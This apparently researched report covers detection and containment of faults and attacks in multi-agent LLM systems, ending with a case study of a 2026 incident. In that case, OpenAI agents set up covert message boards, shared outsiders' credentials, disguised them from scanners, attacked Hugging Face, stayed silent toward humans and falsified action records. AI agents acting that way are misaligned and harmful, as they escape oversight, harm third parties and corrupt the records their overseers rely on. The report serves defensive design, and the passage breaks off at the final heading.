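The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a healthy error and the median. If the median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. If healthy errors follow a bell curve, 0.13% exceed a threshold set this way.

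That still allows many false alarms. With eight agents, each message goes through nine tests, one for each agent and one for the whole group. If the tests were independent, about 1.2% of healthy messages would fail at least one, and 46% of healthy 50-message tasks would include a false alarm. The researchers also tried multipliers other than 3 and found that detection was most stable between 2 and 4. Lower values caused too many false alarms, and higher ones missed more attacks.

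### How *CASPIAN* estimates influence

*CASPIAN* (May 2026) needs no training on attacks or healthy runs. After each turn of the conversation, it updates its estimate of who influences whom:

1. It sorts the turn's events into four channels: messages, memory, tools and execution. The execution channel covers how an agent ran, such as how long it took, how many tokens it used and whether it hit an error.
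2. For each pair of agents and each channel, it predicts the receiving agent's behaviour from that agent's own past.
3. It measures how well the sending agent's activity explains whatever the prediction missed. The result is the influence of one agent on the other through that channel.
4. It combines the four channels into one influence matrix, with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient, and rescales the entries so that busy agents don't dominate.
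5. It computes the two largest singular values of the matrix, λ₁ and λ₂. These are the strengths of the main pattern of influence and of the next one independent of it.

If the payer always pays after an approval, its own history largely predicts the payment, so the link from the approver gets a low value. But if the payer suddenly changes its list of accounts after a note from the researcher, its history doesn't predict the change, so the link from the researcher gets a high value.

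All this adds between 84 and 287 milliseconds to an average turn, less than 1% of the turn's duration, and requires no extra calls to a language model.

Influence here means that one agent's activity helps predict another's, not necessarily that it causes it. If a user sends both agents the same urgent request and the researcher reacts first, the researcher may appear to have caused the payer's later reaction. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the effect of an error more directly by running each task with and without a planted disturbance and comparing what each agent received and produced. They used those local measurements to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output, and their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A breaker can't run every live task twice, but a designer could use such trials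 beforehand to find the links where errors grow.

### A worked matrix

Take three of the purchasing agents over two turns. Nobody influences the researcher, and the strengths below leave out *CASPIAN*'s rescaling:

| Turn | Sender | Influence on the approver | Influence on the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Approver | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Researcher | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | Approver | 0 | 0.42 |

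Since each sender here has one recipient and each recipient has one sender, the singular values are simply the strengths of the links. λ₁ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and λ₂ from 0.10 to 0.42. *CASPIAN* defines the gap between them as:

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

The gap narrows from 0.80 to 0.30 because the second link has nearly caught up with the first. The sum of the two values grows by a factor of 1.7, from 0.60 to 1.02.

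*CASPIAN* starts to watch a group when the sum has grown, the gap has narrowed and λ₁ has risen since the previous turn, all of which are true here. It then declares a cascade immediately if two more checks succeed. The first requires either an abrupt change in the ratio λ₂/λ₁, called a phase shift, or influence spread over several channels, for which two channels with equal shares are enough. The second requires a path through the group whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the links.

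If the immediate checks fail, *CASPIAN* checks whether the pattern persists over a window of 1/g turns, rounded up and including the current turn. A gap g of 0.3, for example, gives a window of four turns. *CASPIAN* declares a cascade at the end of the window if the watch condition was true in at least half of those turns and at least one of them had a phase shift or spread across channels.

*CASPIAN*'s tests provide some evidence for waiting. Attacks that failed disturbed the pattern for a few turns before it recovered, while successful ones kept the gap narrow for many turns. But the waiting window gets longer as the gap narrows, from two turns at a gap of 0.5 to ten at 0.1, so the strongest signs of trouble lead to the longest waits unless the immediate checks succeed. The cost rule favors a shorter wait, because H shrinks with every turn in which a fault spreads.

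### Problems in the published formulas

The rescaling in the paper divides each entry by the square root of the product of the sender's total influence and the recipient's total. In the worked example this turns both links into 1 on both turns, since 0.60/√(0.60 × 0.60) = 1. For any influence matrix, this rescaling fixes λ₁ at 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. λ₁ could then hardly rise, but the watch condition depends on its rising. The paper's graphs show influence growing and shrinking, so the software presumably measures strength differently.

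Without the rescaling, the formulas for the immediate checks are too easy to satisfy. The phase-shift test is met when the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ is larger than the amount by which the gap narrowed. In the example, the ratio goes from 0.2 to 0.7, an absolute change of 0.5 and a relative change of 2.5. Because the ratio starts below 1, the relative change is always larger than the absolute change, so any narrowing of the gap counts as a phase shift. The path test has a similar flaw if a single link counts as a path, because the strongest link is never weaker than the average.

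The watch condition would then be enough to trip the breaker, and changes of any size can meet it. If λ₁ and the ratio rose and fell at random and independently, a healthy group would meet the condition on about a quarter of its turns. Removing the path test changed the reported results, so the researchers' software is probably stricter than the formulas. A company that builds its own version from the paper should test it on healthy runs before letting it stop anything.

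### Results in four frameworks

The researchers took 727 scenarios from the *TAMAS* and *ACIArena* benchmarks, 169 of them benign and 558 with attacks. They ran each one in four frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, mainly with GPT-5.4, for a total of 2,908 runs. On AutoGen, the detectors compared as follows:

| Detector | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Attacks caught within five turns of injection |
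|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, a message classifier | 28% | 20% |
| Judge reading one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Judge reading the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| *G-Safeguard* | 62% | 48% |
| *BlindGuard* | 65% | 52% |
| *CASPIAN* | 87% | 79% |

The graph-based detectors did better than the message classifier and slightly better than the ten-turn judge, which suggests that the pattern of interaction carries useful information. Much of *CASPIAN*'s lead over them probably comes from its access to more channels. Using messages alone, it caught 61% of attacks across all four frameworks. Adding memory and tools raised the figure to 75%, and adding execution records raised it to 79%. A company that records only its agents' messages should therefore expect results closer to *BlindGuard*'s.

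Results were weaker on MetaGPT and LLM Debate. On MetaGPT, *CASPIAN* caught 72% to 78% of attacks, depending on the benchmark and type of attack, and 63% to 69% within five turns. *CASPIAN* attributes this to specialised roles and reused memory, which make influence build up more slowly. On LLM Debate, the detailed results are 72% to 76% overall and 72% to 79% within five turns. The paper's comparison with other detectors gives 84% instead, but the detailed results average about 74%, which is the safer figure for planning.

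*CASPIAN* can also help decide where to cut communication. On the three frameworks where the researchers tested this, it identified the agent where the attack began for 73% to 86% of successful attacks.

### What the 5% false positive rate covers

The 87% comes from *CASPIAN*'s score for whole runs, with the threshold set so that 5% of benign runs exceeded it. The 79% within five turns comes from its breaker rule, which gives only a yes or a no and so has a single false positive rate. *CASPIAN* doesn't report how often this rule raises an alarm on benign runs.

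The rule and the score clearly trip at different points. On LLM Debate, the rule caught more attacks within five turns than the score caught in whole runs, for every type of attack on both benchmarks. The rule's false positive rate could therefore be well above 5%, so a designer can't assume from the two results that one breaker would catch 79% of attacks early and stop only one healthy run in 20.

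On AutoGen, only about eight runs from the 169 benign scenarios set the threshold for the 5% rate, so the true rate could be roughly 2% to 9%. All 69 benign *ACIArena* scenarios were mathematics or coding tasks, so they cover a narrow range of benign work.

Attacks made up 77% of the scenarios, far above any likely base rate. Such high shares are common in the field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. Where test sets mixed attacks or anomalies with healthy runs, the harmful share ranged from 16% to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied it. One of the paper's own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12 false alarms for each true alarm if 2% of sessions contained an attack.

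*CASPIAN* would do better at the same base rate. About 26% of its alarms would be real, or 16% if its false positive rate were actually 9%. A halt would therefore be justified when H is more than about three to five times C.

Healthy work that resembles an attack affects the share of alarms that are real as much as the number of attacks does. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the mix of ordinary and difficult harmless sessions, that share ranged from 4% to 12%. Detectors they trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. *CASPIAN* may transfer better because it needs no training, but it still needs a score threshold set from healthy runs of the system it monitors.

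### Would close teamwork look the same?

In *CASPIAN*, benign runs kept a wide gap on average, even when the agents were busy. Attacks narrowed the gap by 59% to 85%, most when attackers coordinated several agents. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary activity in these benchmarks differs from an attack. But an average can hide brief dips in individual runs, and some healthy kinds of work naturally produce a narrow gap.

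A narrow gap between λ₁ and λ₂ can mean that the agents are doing two separate jobs of similar size. Suppose the researcher sends details to the price checker for one order while the approver instructs the payer about another. If each link has a strength of 0.60 and the pairs exchange nothing, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.60 and the gap is zero. A group that acts as one can have a wide gap, such as 0.75 for five agents that all influence each other equally.

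The planner's morning review of 20 suppliers shows the same problem. When the planner starts 20 helpers at once, there is only one pattern of influence, so λ₂ is zero and the gap is 1. The gap does better here than the simple message limit, which tripped falsely. But if the helpers reply while the planner is sending them further instructions, and the influence is equally strong in both directions, the gap falls to zero. If λ₁ also rises slightly, the healthy review meets the watch condition.

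Large bursts of follow-up work are normal too. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents with no attacker. Most claims led to little further work, but a few led to a great deal, and a small number of agents did much of it. Burst sizes followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a limit. If the exponent is 2.5, about 3% of the bursts that follow the power law would be at least ten times the size where it begins, and 0.1% would be at least a hundred times that size, as long as those sizes are below the limit. A sample of 169 healthy runs may therefore contain none of the largest bursts.

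Venkatesh, who also led the work on *CASPIAN*, and Cui don't regard the large bursts as harmful in themselves, because agents need them to explore difficult problems. Problems arose when agents kept opening new lines of work without combining the results. Prompting the agents to merge their results at that point improved their success rate, so halting them isn't the only useful response to an unusual pattern.

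A company could run the detector on records of past work to estimate how often it would mistake the agents' normal teamwork for an attack. The records should include the company's busiest days and jobs that ran in parallel, as well as typical orders. Every alarm on a run that people have checked and found healthy is a false trip the live breaker would have made.

### Waiting for the pattern to persist

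Waiting improves accuracy only up to a point. With a fixed window of three turns instead of its variable one, *CASPIAN* caught 74% of attacks across all frameworks, and 72% within five turns of injection. With a fixed window of ten turns, it caught 77%, but only 65% within five turns. The variable window did better on both measures, catching 79% overall and 74% within five turns.

If the watch condition is first met two turns after an attack and the gap is 0.3, the four-turn window ends on the fifth turn, which can already be late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its visible effect, with a range of two to eight. Those steps may not match *CASPIAN*'s turns exactly, but if they are similar, many faults will have done visible damage by the time a five-turn alarm arrives.

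Once the watch condition is met, the breaker could hold payments and other irreversible actions while it waits, and let the remaining messages through. If the pattern fades, it releases the held actions. If the pattern persists, a person or program should check what the agents have been passing on, because the score shows where influence is unusual but not whether the content is wrong. In the purchasing chain, the payer acts at the third handoff, so without this hold the money would be gone before a four-turn window ended.

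## Experiments on how much to stop after an alarm

How strong a warning has to be depends on what the trip stops. Suppose the purchasing company's breaker can hold one payment until an employee phones the supplier, pause every order that used the researcher's data, or stop all purchasing for a morning. A false trip costs $30, $300 or $3,000. A wrong payment loses $2,030, which is C + H in the earlier example. The cost rule then gives the probability of a real fault needed to justify each halt:

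| What the trip stops | Cost of a false trip | Probability needed, one payment at risk | Probability needed, ten payments at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | $30 | 1.5% | 1.5%, but it saves only one |
| Every order that used the researcher's data | $300 | 15% | 1.5% |
| All purchasing | $3,000 | Never worthwhile | 15% |

About 14% of the original breaker's trips were correct. That rate is high enough to justify holding one payment, but not pausing the researcher's other orders unless the fault threatens several payments.

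### Tracing who read a bad output

The narrowest response is to stop the agent that made the mistake, but by then other agents may have read its output. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared treating only the attacked agents with also treating the agents they had misled. When the misled agents kept talking, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 points higher for planted memories and 30 points higher for attacks through tools.

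*Airlock* (November 2026) finds these later readers. On each computer, a program outside the agents handles every message, file access and external action. Agents don't hold the credentials for devices or other services, so they can't bypass it. The program logs events in order, and a central controller joins the logs into a graph of which task read which output. If a task doesn't declare which inputs it used, the controller counts all of its inputs as used.

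When an alarm flags an output, the controller traces forward from it. A task becomes tainted if it reads the flagged output, or anything that another task produced after becoming tainted. Suppose the researcher writes the wrong account number in the order file at 10:00 and the approver reads it at 10:02. The approval the approver sends at 10:03 is tainted, and so is the payer once it reads that approval. A message the approver sent at 10:01 is clean.

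The default response, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task, revokes its power to act outside the system, and holds the tainted files and pending actions.

### The smart-home test

The researchers tried this on a service in which an assistant answers users and controls a desk lamp. At startup, a planner gives the assistant a device schedule that contains a false entry, and the assistant's memory carries the entry into every later turn. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

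In the late-alarm test, the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and seven bad lamp commands had gone through. Without a response, another 13 followed. The averages after the alarm were:

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Replies affected by the bad schedule | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
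| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output had no effect, because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the output prevented every bad command and kept all 45 replies correct. Both tracing methods averaged only nine correct replies in that case, because their holds usually arrived after the first read. A breaker should therefore block the flagged output immediately and trace its readers afterwards.

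When the alarm came late, full quarantine did no better than stopping the team, because all the assistant's work depended on the schedule. The minimum cut let the assistant keep replying, but none of its replies was correct, so this is an improvement only if a wrong reply does much less harm than a wrong action.

The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. The 99th-percentile delay for a control message to the busiest computer was at most 2.3 seconds, so there was normally time to stop the command. A payment due one second after an alarm might go out before the hold arrived. Cancelling queued commands would have helped little, because agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions by the time the alarm came.

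### Choosing the cheapest cut

The minimum cut tries to stop less than full quarantine does. The controller maps every route from tainted work to the actions it must prevent, such as payments. Each switch, such as holding a message, pausing a task or revoking a permission, closes some routes and has a cost based on the healthy work it interrupts. The controller looks for the cheapest set of switches that leaves no route open. It counts a switch only if:

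current time + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action

The defaults are 0.05 seconds for the allowance and 0.4 seconds for the delay. Suppose the payer is about to pay the wrong account while it handles ten healthy orders. Holding that payment interrupts no healthy work, so it gets the minimum penalty of 0.01. Revoking the payer's permission to pay carries a penalty of 0.5 per healthy order, or about 5. If the payment is two seconds away, the controller holds it. If it is 0.3 seconds away, the controller treats both switches as too late and adds a wider hold on whatever is leaving the tainted tasks.

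Agents keep working during this calculation, so a cut based on old logs could miss a message. The controller therefore keeps extra holds in place until every computer involved has confirmed its switches and the controller has read that computer's log up to that point. It then recalculates and lifts the holds it no longer needs. *Airlock* proves that no tainted action can reach a protected target after this point if the alarm identified the true source and every action passes through the system. In the main trials, reaching this point took a median of 0.18 seconds.

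### The wider trials

The researchers also compared responses in 54 runs of workflows with seven agents. Simple programs played the agents, so every response faced the same plan and the same fault:

| What the response stops | Runs with no bad action after the alarm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's future links | 12 of 54 | 100% |
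| The faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Every task downstream in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Every protected action, by any agent | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Everything tainted (full quarantine) | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| The cheapest sufficient set (minimum cut) | 54 of 54 | 100% |

The minimum cut's advantage is smaller than the medians suggest. In 48 matched runs, it kept only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. A simpler method that picked switches one at a time did about as well. The researchers had predicted that the cut would contain more faults than a basic trace-and-hold method when tainted tasks took extra actions, but both methods contained every fault. The cut was clearly better only when the fault spread as fast as the test allowed. In that case, it kept all the healthy work, compared with 54% for full quarantine.

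An even simpler rule holds only the protected actions of tainted tasks and lets the tasks continue. In simulations where the fault did not spread further, this rule matched the minimum cut in 839 of 840 runs. When the fault kept spreading, the rule's share of clean runs was 5.3 percentage points lower. A company worried mainly about wrong payments would get most of the protection by holding the payments of tainted tasks.

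The controls built into existing software did worse. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented further bad actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 but kept no healthy work. Rerunning LangGraph from a state saved before the fault prevented bad actions in all 18 runs, but it repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions. Such repetition could make the purchasing company pay suppliers twice.

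Language models took part in 161 further runs, in which agents prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar with one false booking. The agents carried out 135 wrong actions after the alarm when there was no response, and none with either of *Airlock*'s responses. When the false booking came from the root planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly. The cut preserved useful answers here because only one booking was wrong.

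### What the trials leave out

Most of these trials started from an alarm that correctly identified the faulty output. In 36 others, the alarm identified only a later symptom, and the controller started tracing from there. The controller prevented further bad actions in 27 of these but failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the true source had also fed other branches. The comparisons included no false alarms, so they don't measure how much disruption a false trip would cause. They also exclude agents that adapt to evade the system, for instance by passing information through a channel it doesn't log.

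The controller also works poorly with large groups. With 63 agents, it fell so far behind in reading logs that it never confirmed containment in 22 runs, and only one run had no bad action after the alarm. At the largest setting, the typical delay was 52 to 91 seconds. The controller did correctly report containment as unknown, and it released no holds early. The researchers put the limit at roughly ten agents on three computers, so this version could not have monitored the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem.

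### Stopping the power to act

Pausing an agent doesn't necessarily stop the actions it has already started. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six agent frameworks. In all five that can ask for approval before an action, another action in the same step could go ahead while the first waited. Some cancelled actions also took effect after the framework had reported them stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's scheduled jobs, queued requests and delegated credentials can persist after the agent's process ends.

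A hold is more reliable where the action happens, such as in the payment software. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, attacked a group of four agents in which only one could act on the outside world. The attack always compromised the agent that checked the work, but a separate permission check blocked every unsafe action. The permission check protects the outside world but does not correct the agents' beliefs, so a compromised agent can still mislead the others.

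Withdrawing permission can also stop too much. If the planner and the approver can each authorise the payer, and the breaker withdraws the approver's authorisation, the payer should still be able to work for the planner. *VERA* (2026) removes authority only from agents whose chains of permission all ran through the withdrawn link. In all 320 test cases where an agent had another valid source of authority, the agent kept its authority. A method that cuts off the whole branch would have revoked it.

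### Narrow holds and sensitive triggers

False trips do a lot of harm when each one ends the whole job. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a rule-based checker in six simulated business workflows with 6 to 15 agents. The checker halted 94 runs, and 35 of the halts (37%) were false. If false halts count as failed work, the guarded agents did worse than unguarded ones in four of the six workflows. Elina, who works for the checker's maker, published these figures to correct an earlier version that had counted many false halts as successes.

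*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that even an accurate detector can make agents perform worse if stepping in makes more runs fail than it rescues.

A narrow hold does less damage, so the company can use a more sensitive trigger for it. The original breaker flags 58 of 1,000 orders and catches eight of the ten wrong account numbers. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 120 orders and catch all ten. Only two of the 62 extra alarms would be real, but that 3.2% is above the 1.5% needed to justify holding one payment. Phone calls for the 60 extra false alarms would cost $1,800, and stopping two more wrong payments would save $4,000. If each alarm instead paused every order that used the researcher's data, the 60 extra false alarms would cost $18,000. The company should therefore use the lower threshold for single payments and a higher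 one for wider halts. *AgentTether* (2026) similarly applies its most sensitive thresholds to destructive actions and its least sensitive ones to gathering information, and it chooses the least disruptive response.

The hold also has to be reversible. *Airlock* can lift its holds but cannot undo its revocations. Full quarantine uses both, so a healthy task quarantined after a false alarm would not get its permission back.

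The wording of the alarm matters too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that some agents damaged correct work when users falsely accused them of mistakes. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this over-correction by about 72%. When the breaker holds an order, it should tell the agents that a check is under way, not that they have made an error.

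### What to clean before messages resume

Marking a false record as invalid may not keep agents from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Two of the systems, one by default and the other with a filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first. In more than 40% of trials, agents then took the action that the new policy prohibited.

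Erasing all of an agent's memory is too drastic. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs in 150 cases where a known faulty memory had led an agent to a wrong answer. Erasing all memory corrected 41% of the answers and destroyed every good record. Deleting the faulty memory and redoing only the affected steps that the answer needed corrected 85%, but only about 63% of all the answers were still correct when the agent repeated the request. Redoing most of the steps corrected 84%, and about 78% of all the answers were still correct on the repeat, but it needed 24 model calls per case instead of about six. The extra calls are probably worthwhile before an agent makes a payment.

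Agents further down the chain may have to repeat their work as well. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the source of an attack and then had the affected agents redo their steps in order. In chains of agents, attacks through tools succeeded 6% of the time with this method, compared with 27% with a defence that cut suspicious agents' links and 24% with one that removed the agents. Some of the difference may come from how well each method found the affected agents.

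Rereading the original sources often takes fewer tokens than repairing memory. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two on medical records after a source had been withdrawn or replaced. In a test with records of up to about 10,000 tokens, rereading only the current, permitted sources used the fewest tokens at every length. The tests used two small models and no attackers.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing everything derived from a bad record first, and then returning only what passes a check. In the purchasing company, the reset could work like this:

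1. The breaker holds every order and note that used the disputed account number. Other orders continue.
2. An employee phones the supplier and enters the confirmed number in the register.
3. The agents discard the old number, read the register again and redo the affected orders.
4. A program compares each order with the register and releases those that match.

The employee settles the disputed fact, and the program handles the routine releases. Agents should not declare themselves clean, and the trace alone isn't enough to clear them, because it records what they read but not whether they believed it. When *Airlock* monitored three coding agents revising a document, it marked 11 of 22 shared notes as tainted because of three readings of an outdated version. An agent that opened a tainted file to repair it could also set off new calculations. *Airlock* suggests that someone explicitly endorse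 repaired files, so that agents that read them later no longer count as tainted.

The breaker also has to clear its own state. In Elina's tests, 22 of the 35 false halts happened because the breaker kept state from earlier trials, which made its checks stricter on new, healthy work.

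## A case from operation: the OpenAI agents' message board of 2026

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training in isolation began leaving each other notes in a shared software store. Staff noticed signs of this more than once, yet in July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because no researcher planted the fault or timed the alarms, the case shows what warnings real operators received and how they responded.

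### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to everything outside it, and meant most of the agents to work alone. They could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and many used the same login. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
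|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the store asking others for a missing file | None |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No halt |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a port sweep, and responders trace it to agents using the board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the store unavailable | Responders take it offline and rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July |
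| 8 July | Agents start a new board in the rebuilt store | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity involving the store's accounts | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

A port sweep is a search for machines on a network that accept connections. The July tests used ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

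Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and didn't find evidence that OpenAI agents were involved until 20 July.

The early warnings reached different people. One team saw the board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a break-in at the store and repaired the store. A cumulative sum test can add up weak warnings like these, but only if they all reach the same place.

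### How the second board grew

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

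Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent showed that it could read files there, the share rose above 90% within hours.

An unplanned stoppage showed that removing the leading agents would slow the attack but not end it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the shared credentials and kept going until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

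These findings have some limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The message counts are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motives, which required the model to interpret long and often obscure reasoning.

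### When each signal appeared

The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Five signals appeared before it:

| Signal | Date | Time before the first leak | Narrowest useful halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning about leaving a note | 12 May | About 60 days | One agent |
| A message in an unapproved channel | 12 May | About 60 days | Agents' writing to the store |
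| A port sweep | 27 June | About 14 days | One test run |
| Traffic heavy enough to cause an outage | 4 July | About 6 days | The store, which had already failed |
| Hugging Face credentials on the board | 10 July | 19 hours | Every test whose agents could read the board |

The later signals gave stronger evidence of danger, but a halt had to cover more agents and left less time to act.

### An unapproved channel as a trigger

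Agents that are supposed to work alone have no legitimate messages to send each other, so a breaker can trip on any message between them without judging whether its content is true or harmful. If a breaker had blocked the first note, one agent would have lost the chance to ask for a file.

Blocking agents from writing to the store would probably have done little damage even later. In an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues found that, apart from the messages, fewer than 5% of the entries in the part of the store used for the main board looked like ordinary package use.

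A rule against all writing could still cause false trips. OpenAI found that improvised channels sometimes began when an agent saved a note for its own use or tested a system, and another agent found it. The first known file from an agent appeared in the store on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. A breaker could log such files and trip only when an agent opens one that another agent wrote. It would then have tripped around 13 May, when other agents began finding the notes.

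This case shows that an unapproved channel can appear weeks before serious harm, and that trained staff can see it and let it continue, but one case can't show how often such channels lead to harm. To estimate that, OpenAI would also have to count the channels that led to no harm, and it says only that it found rare cases of improvised channels in the training of some models. The argument for this trigger therefore depends more on how little a narrow halt disrupts than on a known probability of disaster.

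### The port sweep and the decision not to stop

A port sweep is ambiguous in a hacking test, because an agent may need to scan its assigned target. A breaker that tripped on every scan would stop healthy tests. But the responders on 27 June had already investigated and knew that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders still advised against stopping the run.

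The halt after the July outage stopped tests for about two days, which gives a rough idea of how much time an earlier pause would have taken. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Suppose a two-day pause in June could have prevented a 30-day stoppage, and that every lost day matters equally. Then C is 2 days and H is 28, so the pause would have been worthwhile if its chance of preventing the stoppage was above 2/30, or about 7%. Counting the harm to Hugging Face would lower that threshold.

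A pause alone might not have prevented anything, however, since the one in July did not.

### Why counting messages was not enough

Traffic volume led to a halt only when the store failed, 53 days after the first note. A lower threshold might have caused a halt sooner, but the new board's traffic was probably small compared with normal traffic. Its first 1,188 messages arrived at about 400 an hour, which would have added only 2% to the total if 20,000 agents were each fetching one package an hour.

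The count also depends on what the breaker treats as a message. Agents split files into pieces to post them, so about 5,200 files took up roughly 970,000 entries. A breaker that counted entries would mostly measure file sharing, and one long harmless file could add more to the count than a hundred short messages containing credentials.

A stronger argument against relying on counts comes from OpenAI's review of one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

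Suppose a breaker finds 100 unauthorised messages a day at the start of training and 100 at the end, but the number that share data rises from one to ten. A trigger based on the message count would not detect that increase. If each ordinary message scored 1 point and each one that shared data scored 20, the total score would rise from 119 to 290. The breaker would have to read the messages to score them, which is slower than counting and introduces errors. The finding also comes from a single run, so other models may behave differently.

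### Credentials on the board

Agents had shared credentials on the first board. On the new board, an agent posted a key for another company's customer on 9 July, and on the morning of 10 July an agent posted 14 working credentials it had found in a public dataset, all for Hugging Face accounts. A circuit breaker triggered by the posting of outsiders' credentials could therefore have tripped more than once before the attack.

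Shared credentials are less likely than a port sweep to cause a false trip, because programs can often recognise credentials by their format and the agents had no legitimate reason to exchange other people's. A breaker could still miss some, since agents sometimes disguised credentials to get past a scanner. A trip would need to cover many agents, because any that had read the board could already have copied the credentials. The owner would also have to cancel the credentials, because deleting the message would not remove those copies.

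OpenAI's shared login made it harder to halt only some of the agents. If many agents use one login, withdrawing it cuts all of them off from the packages they need. With separate logins, responders could have withdrawn access from the agents that were posting and left the others working.

### What the agents wrote in their reasoning

The agents often stated their plans openly in the reasoning they wrote before acting. In its reasoning, the first agent considered leaving a note, and then it left one. Others recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

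The agents did not report the problem. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records they had and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does describe agents that refused to join the group and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This account qualifies the Cooperative AI Foundation's statement that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the group.

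OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That judgement is made in hindsight, and during its review of the incident OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. It gives no false positive rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every plan to exploit software would trip constantly in a hacking test, where exploiting software is the task.

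Paging staff would not have guaranteed a halt either. The security tool had alerted them two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

Reading reasoning on this scale is also expensive. The METR and Redwood investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits for roughly 1,300 records, or about $300 each. Live monitoring could cost much less because it wouldn't need to search each record repeatedly for different things. But one of the investigation's searches missed clear examples of the behaviour it was looking for, so a second, independent signal would still be useful. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions, so a breaker should rely on records that agents cannot change.

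### Why the July halt did not hold

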